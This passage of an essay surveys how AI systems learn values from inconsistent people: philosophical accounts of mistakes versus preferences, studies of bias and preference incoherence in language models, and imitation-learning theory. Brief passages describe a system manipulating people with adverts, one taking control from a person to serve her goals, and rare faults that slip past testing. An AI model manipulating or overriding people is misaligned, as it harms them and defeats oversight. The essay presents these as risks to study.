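Here $Q(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ is in situation $s$ by the person's own goals, and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses well. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the anti-rational explanations. Assuming noisy rationality works well for random errors, because an action she takes only occasionally looks like a slip, but it goes wrong on systematic errors. The woman in the example skips her tablet every time the phone rings, so a system that makes this assumption would conclude that she prefers to skip it on those nights.

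A better assumption would include particular human biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. But a detailed assumption that is wrong can lead a system to do great harm with high confidence, so Armstrong and Mindermann want to assume as little as possible and learn the rest from data.

We could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. But Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. Alice calls, which ends the betting and sends the money to whoever has the better cards. Perhaps she wants the money and expects to win because of the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, believes from his behaviour that he will win, and hopes to flatter him by losing. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but she makes the same move. If we could read the procedure in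 her head, we would see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But that works only if we know what each step in the procedure refers to, and brains aren't labelled with that information.

People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Language models don't start from bare behaviour. Human text is full of remarks such as "I meant to take my tablet, but the phone rang", and to predict such remarks, a model has to learn how people tell mistakes from preferences. So it may well learn the missing assumptions from its source. This is consistent with the result, which is only that the assumptions have to come from somewhere. But the model would also learn any flaws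 in those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

### Asking people which choices were mistakes

The most direct way to learn which choices were mistakes is to ask the people who made them. This sometimes works very well. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. In one, 84% preferred a sure $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Overall, 73% made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When another 86 students saw the two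 combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

So there was a fact about what these students wanted, even though their choices didn't reflect it. They wanted more money but hadn't done the arithmetic. A model that did the arithmetic would judge better than they did, by their own standards.

Other inconsistencies are harder to resolve. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a version of the Allais paradox, a standard puzzle about risk. Many people would take $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options, so under standard theory anyone who takes the safer option in one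 choice should take it in the other. The theory doesn't determine whether that should be the safer option or the riskier one.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people for the rational answers to such a puzzle. Respondents disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's judgements of their own rationality therefore depend partly on what they have heard and how the question is worded. These judgements are still evidence, but a developer's questionnaire will sometimes influence the answers she gets.

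### What people would want after reflection

If first thoughts are unreliable, perhaps the target should be people's considered thoughts. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of such thinking reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem may adopt the principle that a life counts the same however anyone describes it. She then has to give up one of her two answers, but the principle doesn't determine which. Two thoughtful people could reach different equilibria, and the same person could too if she considered the cases in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann call proposals of this kind underdefined and disputed.

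Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004, under the name coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would have a mandate to act only where those wishes agree, so the proposal, unlike a simple ranking, can leave some questions unsettled.

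But the extrapolation must start from a description of present people that separates their goals from their mistakes, so it needs the same normative assumptions as before. If a system took someone's cruelty for a goal and her occasional kindness for a lapse, more knowledge would only make her more efficiently cruel. Nobody can run the procedure on real people to check the result, either.

Economists have a more modest version called preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen without the distortion that caused them. For Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudging", that means what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

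Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell would reveal the agent's true preferences. The economists who use the method never explain how this inner agent thinks or where its preferences come from. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to more than double its value, so something has gone wrong. But either price could be the mistaken one, and the students may have had no true valuation for ownership to distort.

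The same problem arises with attention. Workers who chose a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to ask for something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. This experiment doesn't justify removing the influence of hunger, because people always choose in some bodily state, and it doesn't show that someone who has just had lunch is a better judge of next week's snack.

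Infante and colleagues accept that some purifications are uncontroversial. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, she has made a mistake. Her choice can be judged by price, which is a standard outside her own ranking, but the mug case has no such standard.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. We can tell from her other attitudes alone that the binges are the mistake. *The econ within or the econ above* develops a related defence using a structural notion of rationality. On this account, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together, whatever process produced them.

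This answers the objection about psychology, but it doesn't always determine which preferences to keep. The collector's attitudes would be consistent if she dropped any one of her three preferences, and each choice would put a different painting at the top of her ranking. In Hausman's example, by contrast, the woman's regret and her concern for her health both count against the binges. Purification works when a person's other attitudes mostly support the same conclusion, and many of the disputed cases are disputed because those attitudes are divided.

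### Whether evolution discredits the target

Another argument is that even a complete and consistent list of human values would be a bad target for alignment, because evolution shaped those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the reasoning with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to the argument, natural selection similarly favoured values that helped people survive and have children, whether or not those values were correct, so we have no reason to think they are.

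The most ambitious form of the argument concludes that all our values are mistaken beyond repair. If so, no one could identify a target for alignment. Telling an AI to follow the true morality, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because the decision to defer to it is itself one of the suspect judgements. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping versions arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject one philosophical argument than to give up most of what we believe.

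The argument also assumes that moral facts are independent of what people think. An evolutionary explanation of the rules of etiquette couldn't discredit them, because people's attitudes make them the rules. If a person's good likewise depends on what she would judge it to be after reflection, then her wish to avoid pain doesn't need to match a fact independent of her judgment. Dale and Saad warn that this only partly protects values from the argument. People who learn how evolution shaped a value may decide on reflection to drop it.

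That makes narrower debunking arguments more useful than the sweeping one. They might target people's favouritism towards their own group, or their desire for revenge, while leaving other values available to correct these. A model that took such arguments into account could end up with better values than most of the people it learned from. But experts disagree about which arguments work, so a model has no agreed set of good responses to imitate. A system that found bad arguments convincing could also abandon values that people had good reason to give it. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to revise its values too little than to revise them wrongly, because people may be able to correct the first mistake later, whereas the second could be catastrophic in a powerful system. They suggest training it to ask a human overseer before it takes any high-stakes action.

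### When a model's judgement could be better

A model can judge what is good for people better than they do only if there is an answer they would reach from different starting points. Researchers could use the disease problem to look for one. Half of a group would read the version about lives saved and the other half the version about deaths, then everyone would see both and discuss them. If both halves settle on the same programme, those who first chose the other one had made a mistake, and a model that recommends the settled choice from the start has judged better than they did. If the halves still disagree, the model can be more consistent than the group only by picking a side on its behalf. It would serve them better by presenting both descriptions and leaving the decision to them.

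Giving the settled answer more weight than the first one is also an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no amount of watching people can establish it. Anyone who defines alignment by what people would judge when informed and reflective has already made this assumption. It seems reasonable, since people usually prefer their considered judgements to their hasty ones.

Finally, the model must not have caused the agreement itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product and concludes that they really like it. They also show that a system which maximises an irrational person's goals can do better by taking control away from her, even when it has identified those goals correctly. A model that can persuade people to accept its verdicts would pass the test with both halves of the group every time. The test is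 therefore informative only if the people in it can hear other arguments, take their time and reject the model's verdicts.

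## Whether models inherit human inconsistency

A model trained by people who contradict themselves would plausibly contradict itself in the same ways. Researchers have tested this, but the word "inconsistent" covers several faults that they measure differently. A model may share a human reasoning bias, such as giving a higher estimate after reading an irrelevant high number. Its choices may be circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) or change with the wording, so that no single ranking fits them. Or it may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, if the irrelevant number raised its estimate by the same amount every time, its estimates would be biased but repeatable.

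### Human-like biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage of training a model's biases come from. They measured 32 biases with pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model to choose an allocation level, but in one of the two prompts they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of prompt, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model erred in the direction people usually do.

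The researchers fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both of the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, models that share a pretrained base should have similar biases. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

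The scores varied somewhat between seeds, but the models grouped more by pretrained base than by fine-tuning data. On a measure of group distinctness that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained base scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Both numbers are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

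The biases weren't always human ones, which complicates this apparent evidence of inheritance from human text. One test measured how strongly a sure outcome attracts a model, the effect behind the Allais paradox. Another measured whether the believability of a conclusion affects how a model judges a logically valid argument. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50 on these tests, while OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, the opposite of the human direction. (On invalid arguments, both showed the human bias.) Swapping the fine-tuning data mostly left these directions unchanged. So something in pretraining fixed the direction, but it differed between two models that had both learned from human text. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the pretraining text.

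To find out whether a model's bias is human, researchers have to give people the same test. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared the answers of more than 20 models with those of 48 students on tasks about two independent causes of one effect. For example, a car might not start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty. Learning that the tank is empty should make a flat battery seem less likely, since the empty tank already explains the problem. People tend to make too small an adjustment. In tasks with the same structure, the students' estimate for one cause was only about 10 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when the other cause was present than when it was absent. People also tend to treat one cause as evidence about the other before they know anything about the effect, as if an empty tank were evidence about the battery of a car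 that nobody had tried to start.

Most of the models lowered their estimates much more than the students did and treated the causes as independent. A minority showed the human pattern. Adding irrelevant text to the prompts made the models' judgements worse, but asking for step-by-step reasoning largely corrected this.

It's less clear that the models were reasoning better. The tasks gave no base rates, so they had no single correct answer, and the prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes. For example, a driver careless enough to let the tank run dry may well neglect the battery too. Dettki and colleagues think people allow for such hidden factors while most models apply the stated rule strictly. That strictness could be a disadvantage when the rule is incomplete.

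*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a third set of tests, did find biases in all three models it covered: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order of presentation in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases respectively. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Irrelevant cues such as anchors had a smaller effect, shifting judgements by an average of 3 to 8 points out of 100. The main results include no human comparison, so they don't show whether the biases came from people.

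These findings differ partly because the tests differ. The causal tasks state a rule that a model can apply, whereas an opinion question gives it nothing to calculate. The causes of bias may also differ. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces biases to human text, to post-training on biased people's ratings, and to model architecture. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which can make the order of the options matter regardless of the training data. A model that keeps choosing the first option may therefore not have inherited that bias from humans. The biases Huang and colleagues measured also responded differently to a warning in the prompt, which greatly weakened the preference for the first option but made the judgement biases slightly worse.

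Human text can also transmit a bias by describing it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. They said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is no evidence that people like Tenits, because 12 is more than 11. The models favoured Tenits anyway. In another study, the models read the abstract of a scientific review of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then decided whether to accept various bets. The more loss aversion the review reported in people, the more the models showed, although the text described it as a bias. The models had been told to use only the information provided, so they were partly following instructions. The experiments also supplied the text in a prompt, and training on the same text may not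 have the same effect.

### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

Researchers say that a model prefers A to B if it picks A more often. This describes its output and implies nothing about feelings.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct comparison of a model with people. GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices, and 347 Americans did the same kind of task. An inconsistent shopper might buy 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes when meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, then buy 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes when the prices swap. Each time she spends all 100 points, although the other basket would have cost 80. If she wants more of both goods, her choices imply that she likes each basket better than the other.

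The researchers scored each set of choices by how much the budgets would have to shrink for such contradictions to disappear. Perfect consistency scores 1, and the shopper above scores 0.8. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in all four versions of the task, which involved risky investments, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and food. But its consistency dropped significantly when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the prices were the same. It also dropped when the model had to choose from a list of 11 baskets.

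Later researchers asked whether models have consistent values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that they do, and that these values are more than biases repeated from the training data. It had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a score to each outcome, treating any inconsistency as random noise around the scores.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption. If every option has one score and only independent random noise makes choices vary, then

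$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12$$

where $p_{AB}$ is how often the model picks A over B. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule by more than chance could explain in nearly every test, and they still did when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one set of dilemmas, a runaway car has to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

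Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model learns several rankings, each consistent, from millions of authors with incompatible values. A mixture of these rankings can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, just as a majority vote can when every voter is consistent. If they are right, models inherit disagreement between people more than any one person's confusion. Using a statistical model, the researchers found one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas and nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B's, compared with about 2.6 in the pooled answers of many people. But they also found nearly five when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities. People don't have competing values about how many residents a city has, so some of these rankings are probably just patterns of error.

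Models' moral choices also change with how the options are presented. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse, for example a betrayal or an act of cruelty. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, making 60 sets in total. In 36 of them, a single ranking of the wrongs agreed with the model's more probable choice in every pair. When the researchers required each choice to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

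When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to remove an order effect, and what remains may be a real tendency. But a user sees the options in only one order, so the average ranking may be a poor guide to the answer she gets. Wasson and colleagues also took each answer from the first token, before any reasoning, and models that reason first may be more consistent.

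Other tests show how much models differ in consistency. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that, when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that changing the surrounding story shifted some models' choices between a sooner and a later reward by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected other models' choices.

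The one direct comparison with people found the model more consistent, but it used an old model and well-defined tasks with explicit prices. Wording and order still change the choices of much newer models. People's choices also depend on wording, as the disease problem showed, but few of these experiments tested people on the same questions, so they can't establish whether people or models are more consistent.

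In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in return for better work on realistic tasks. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour in other contexts. This is a reason to be less alarmed when such tests find, as they sometimes do, that a model values people of one nationality above another, and equally a reason to be less reassured when a model's stated preferences are consistent and kind.

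### Errors that change between attempts

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory. His evidence was a small survey in which some scientists he knew ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones were generally ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he acknowledged that they may just have found the more intelligent ones harder to understand.

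Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They had models answer the same question many times and split the error into two parts. For a numerical answer $f$ that varies between attempts, and a correct answer $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[f]-y)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attempts. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Bias in this sense covers any steady error, whether or not people make it too.

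Suppose the correct answer is 100. The three models below have the same total error.

| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 98 half the time, 114 half the time | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. For example, a model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9 has an error-incoherence of 0.9, but its total error is only 10.

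Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Hard questions take longer, which explains part of this. But even on a single question, attempts with longer reasoning had more inconsistent errors than shorter ones, though their accuracy was almost the same. Longer reasoning may be a symptom of inconsistency, since a model may continue for longer after its reasoning goes wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error from inconsistency fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

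Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. These models all date from 2025, and the pattern may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

Averaging the probabilities from $E$ attempts by o4-mini cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original value and left the bias unchanged. For the model that alternates between 98 and 114, averaging 16 attempts would reduce the variance from 64 to 4 and the total error from 100 to 40, but no number of attempts could bring the error below 36. Averaging also requires the model to start again, which an agent can't do after it has sent an email or deleted files.

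Error-incoherence compares a model's answers with each other and with the correct answer. It involves no human data, so it can't be used to tell whether inconsistency comes from people. An experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggests that inconsistency can arise without a human source. They trained small models to copy the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. The program followed one fixed rule towards one fixed goal, yet the models' errors became less consistent the longer they ran. Larger models learned the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

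### Whether a more consistent model is better aligned

The usual argument for consistency is that an agent with circular preferences can lose money on every trade, like the collector with her three paintings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that rationality doesn't require an agent to rank everything. An agent that leaves some options unranked can still avoid exploitation if it never accepts something worse than an option it has already turned down. The paper also argues that we learn little about an agent from its coherence alone. In the shopping test, a buyer who spent every point on tomatoes at any price would get a perfect score.

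Sohl-Dickstein thinks inconsistency may even be safer than the steady pursuit of a slightly wrong goal. A capable AI with such a goal could seem cooperative until the goal conflicted with people's interests, but people would notice an incoherent AI because it would cause trouble at every stage. Hägele and colleagues similarly expect advanced systems on complex tasks to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than pursuit of a goal.

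But people notice inconsistency only if it is frequent. If an assistant reveals a customer's password in one conversation out of a thousand, a test of a hundred conversations has about a 10% chance of catching it, while a service with a million conversations a day would leak a thousand passwords a day. A consistent fault shows up the first time somebody tests the right situation, if the tester recognises it as a fault.

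The forecast of accidents also depends on the training goal being right. The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly had correct answers that a program could check. Hägele and colleagues warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Training on human judgement carries that risk whenever raters share a mistake, such as taking a confident tone for honesty. Checking a model for consistency wouldn't reveal this bias. A developer who could see only how much the answers varied, and didn't know that the correct answer was 100, would choose the model that always gives 110, although it is the only one of the three that averaging can't improve.

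## How an imitator can do better than those it imitates

If averaging cannot remove a shared bias, it matters how much it can reduce a model's other errors. A model that has learned its source perfectly performs only as well as the source does on average, so averaging seems at first not to reduce them at all.

### The ceiling on a perfect copy

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for an idealised case. Several experts can answer every question, and chance decides whose answer goes into the training data, with each expert equally likely. The model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern in it. Training it to predict the answers then makes its probabilities equal to the average of the experts' probabilities. If three experts give the right answer 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model gives it 60% of the time. Drawing an answer from such a model amounts to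 picking one of the experts at random and asking her. So if $R(f_i)$ is the score of expert $i$, and $R(\hat f)$ is the score of a model trained on $k$ experts,

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If an imitator's score is the average of its experts' scores, it can't be higher than the best expert's. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model scores higher than every expert who produced its data.

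The proof depends on two conditions that real systems often don't meet. The model must sample its answers from the probabilities it has learned, and every expert must be equally likely to answer any given question.

### Errors that build up over a long task

When a task has many steps, an imitator may not match even the experts' average performance, because of compounding error. Someone who demonstrates driving keeps the car in its lane, so her recordings contain thousands of views from the middle of the road and almost none from the edge. An imitator that drifts a little sees something its examples didn't cover, steers worse and drifts further.

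*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how many more mistakes an imitator can make than the expert when one mistake can lead to others. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert gets into, and the task has $T$ steps. The chance that it makes a first mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, and that mistake can lead to mistakes on up to $T$ steps, so it makes at most $T^2\epsilon$ extra mistakes on average. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a first mistake is at most 10% and the bound is 10 extra mistakes. On 100 unrelated questions, the same error rate would give an average of 0.1 mistakes.

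Real examples come close to this worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which a model learns to predict each item from the correct previous one, then has to work from its own predictions. The paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same 100 steps and 0.1% error rate.

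Their remedy, a method called DAgger, starts by training the learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the action she would have taken. The researchers add these labels to the data, retrain and repeat. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The bound becomes roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. If a wrong step adds at most three mistakes before the expert has recovered, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps gives a bound of about 0.3 mistakes instead of 10. If a wrong step can't be repaired, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the corrections don't improve the bound.

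The same gap exists in examples of good character. Honest advisers seldom lie to their clients, so transcripts of their conversations contain few examples of admitting a lie. A model trained on them has little to imitate when it has just misled a user. Correcting the model's own conversations would help, provided the person correcting them notices the lie.

Later work makes the quadratic bound seem less inevitable for text. The pretraining loss, summed over a document's tokens, is the negative log probability of the whole document, so minimising it fits whole sequences as well as single steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this to show that the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given level of performance doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Their result assumes that the range of the total score doesn't grow with task length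 and that the model can represent the expert exactly. In their experiments, imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks, and small tests on text mostly agreed.

No model can exactly represent everybody who writes on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when a model can't represent its source, errors can again grow with the length of the sequence. Next-token prediction can settle on a model whose distance from the source, suitably measured, is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to that length. Other methods avoid this in principle but take far too much computation. They also prove that, for a simplified class of language models and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast method can come close to removing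 the problem.

Imitation is harder for robots, because their actions vary continuously and an imitator can never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. More varied demonstrations help, as does committing to several actions at a time.

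### Choosing the likeliest answer

The first way an imitator can do better than those it imitates is by not choosing its answers at random. A language model assigns a probability to each option, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it picks each option with the probability it assigned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it picks the most likely option more often, and at zero it always does.

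In effect, it then takes a majority vote of the people in its data. Suppose each question had only two possible answers, and each of the three experts' success rates above were the same on every question. The model would give the right answer a probability of 60%, so at temperature 1 it would be right 60% of the time. With the same training but a temperature near zero, it would always be right, although the best expert is right only 70% of the time.

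A model can do better than a single expert it imitates if her mistakes are random. Suppose a doctor choosing among four treatments knows the right one 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all four. She is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong treatment 10% of the time, so a model that copies her most likely choice is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any expert of that kind. For a group of experts, they prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats every member exactly when always choosing the group's most common answer does.

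The researchers tested this on chess by training language models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a chess site, keeping only games by players below a certain rating. The training data listed the moves as text, without the board, rules or ratings. They then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

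The explanation for the first two is that weak players mostly lose through blunders. A player may move sensibly for half an hour and then leave her queen where her opponent can take it. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one. Stockfish's estimates fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%, mostly through large gains in a small number of positions.

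To explain the third model's result, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. Better players' moves varied less in the positions the researchers could compare, which fits the idea that players rated 1500 are held back by weaknesses most of them share. But this explanation is a hypothesis based on three models, and the comparison covered mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once.

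They also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Every move the models preferred was one their training had made likely.

### Drawing on what different people know

The second way an imitator can do better than those it imitates works even at temperature 1, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. Each is right on 70% of an even mix. If both wrote equally about both subjects, a model that copied them would also be right 70% of the time. But if each writes 90% of the text on her own subject, the model is right on $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 86\%$ of the questions in either field, so it does better than both of them on the even mix without any vote.

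Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and they call the chess effect skill denoising. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that skill selection requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text on that question that she wrote. In other words, whoever writes more about a question should on the whole be the one who knows more about it. Cunningham's astrologers violate this condition.

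Abreu and colleagues tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In one test, 100 experts each had true beliefs about only 20% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing got over 80% of the facts right when it gave its most likely answer, because the experts' true beliefs agreed while their false ones were scattered over many alternatives. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but tended to write about those. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to the facts they knew.

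In both tests at least one expert knew the answer, but a third effect, skill generalization, concerns questions that no expert could answer. Suppose Ann knows that a lamp costs £20 and that a desk and chair cost £150 together. Ben knows that the chair costs £50 and that the desk and lamp cost £120 together. Neither can work out the price of the desk, but anyone who has read what both wrote can see that it is £100. Cunningham gives an algebraic version of this case and calls it interpolation.

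Generalization was much harder for the models. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that combined a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, such as "Where was the founder of this person's employer born?" A model that had learned nearly all the individual facts, and had seen 80,000 such questions within one expert's subject, correctly answered 34% of those that crossed between experts. A shortcut that used only simple patterns in the data scored 20%. Writing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%, but each step is then a question that some expert could have answered.

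The taxonomy leaves out what its authors call skill discovery, presumably an ability that isn't a combination of things the sources already knew. Two more of Cunningham's five mechanisms come closer to that. (The other three are noise, specialisation and interpolation, which correspond to denoising, selection and generalization.)

One of the two is better priors, meaning better assumptions about which patterns to expect. A model trained on centuries of astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that its answer might then depend on the prompt. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model predicts what an astronomer would reply. If given the start of a log entry recording where Venus was seen on 16 June, it predicts the observation, and could be right where the astronomer is wrong. When he wrote in 2023, Cunningham had no clear example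 of a language model doing this.

The other is tacit knowledge. People can recognise a persuasive paragraph or a beautiful picture without being able to produce one or explain how they recognise it. A model that has learned to predict their reactions can search for the paragraph that gets the strongest reaction. Training on human ratings works this way, and the model inherits any flaws in those reactions.

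### Four meanings of "better than people"

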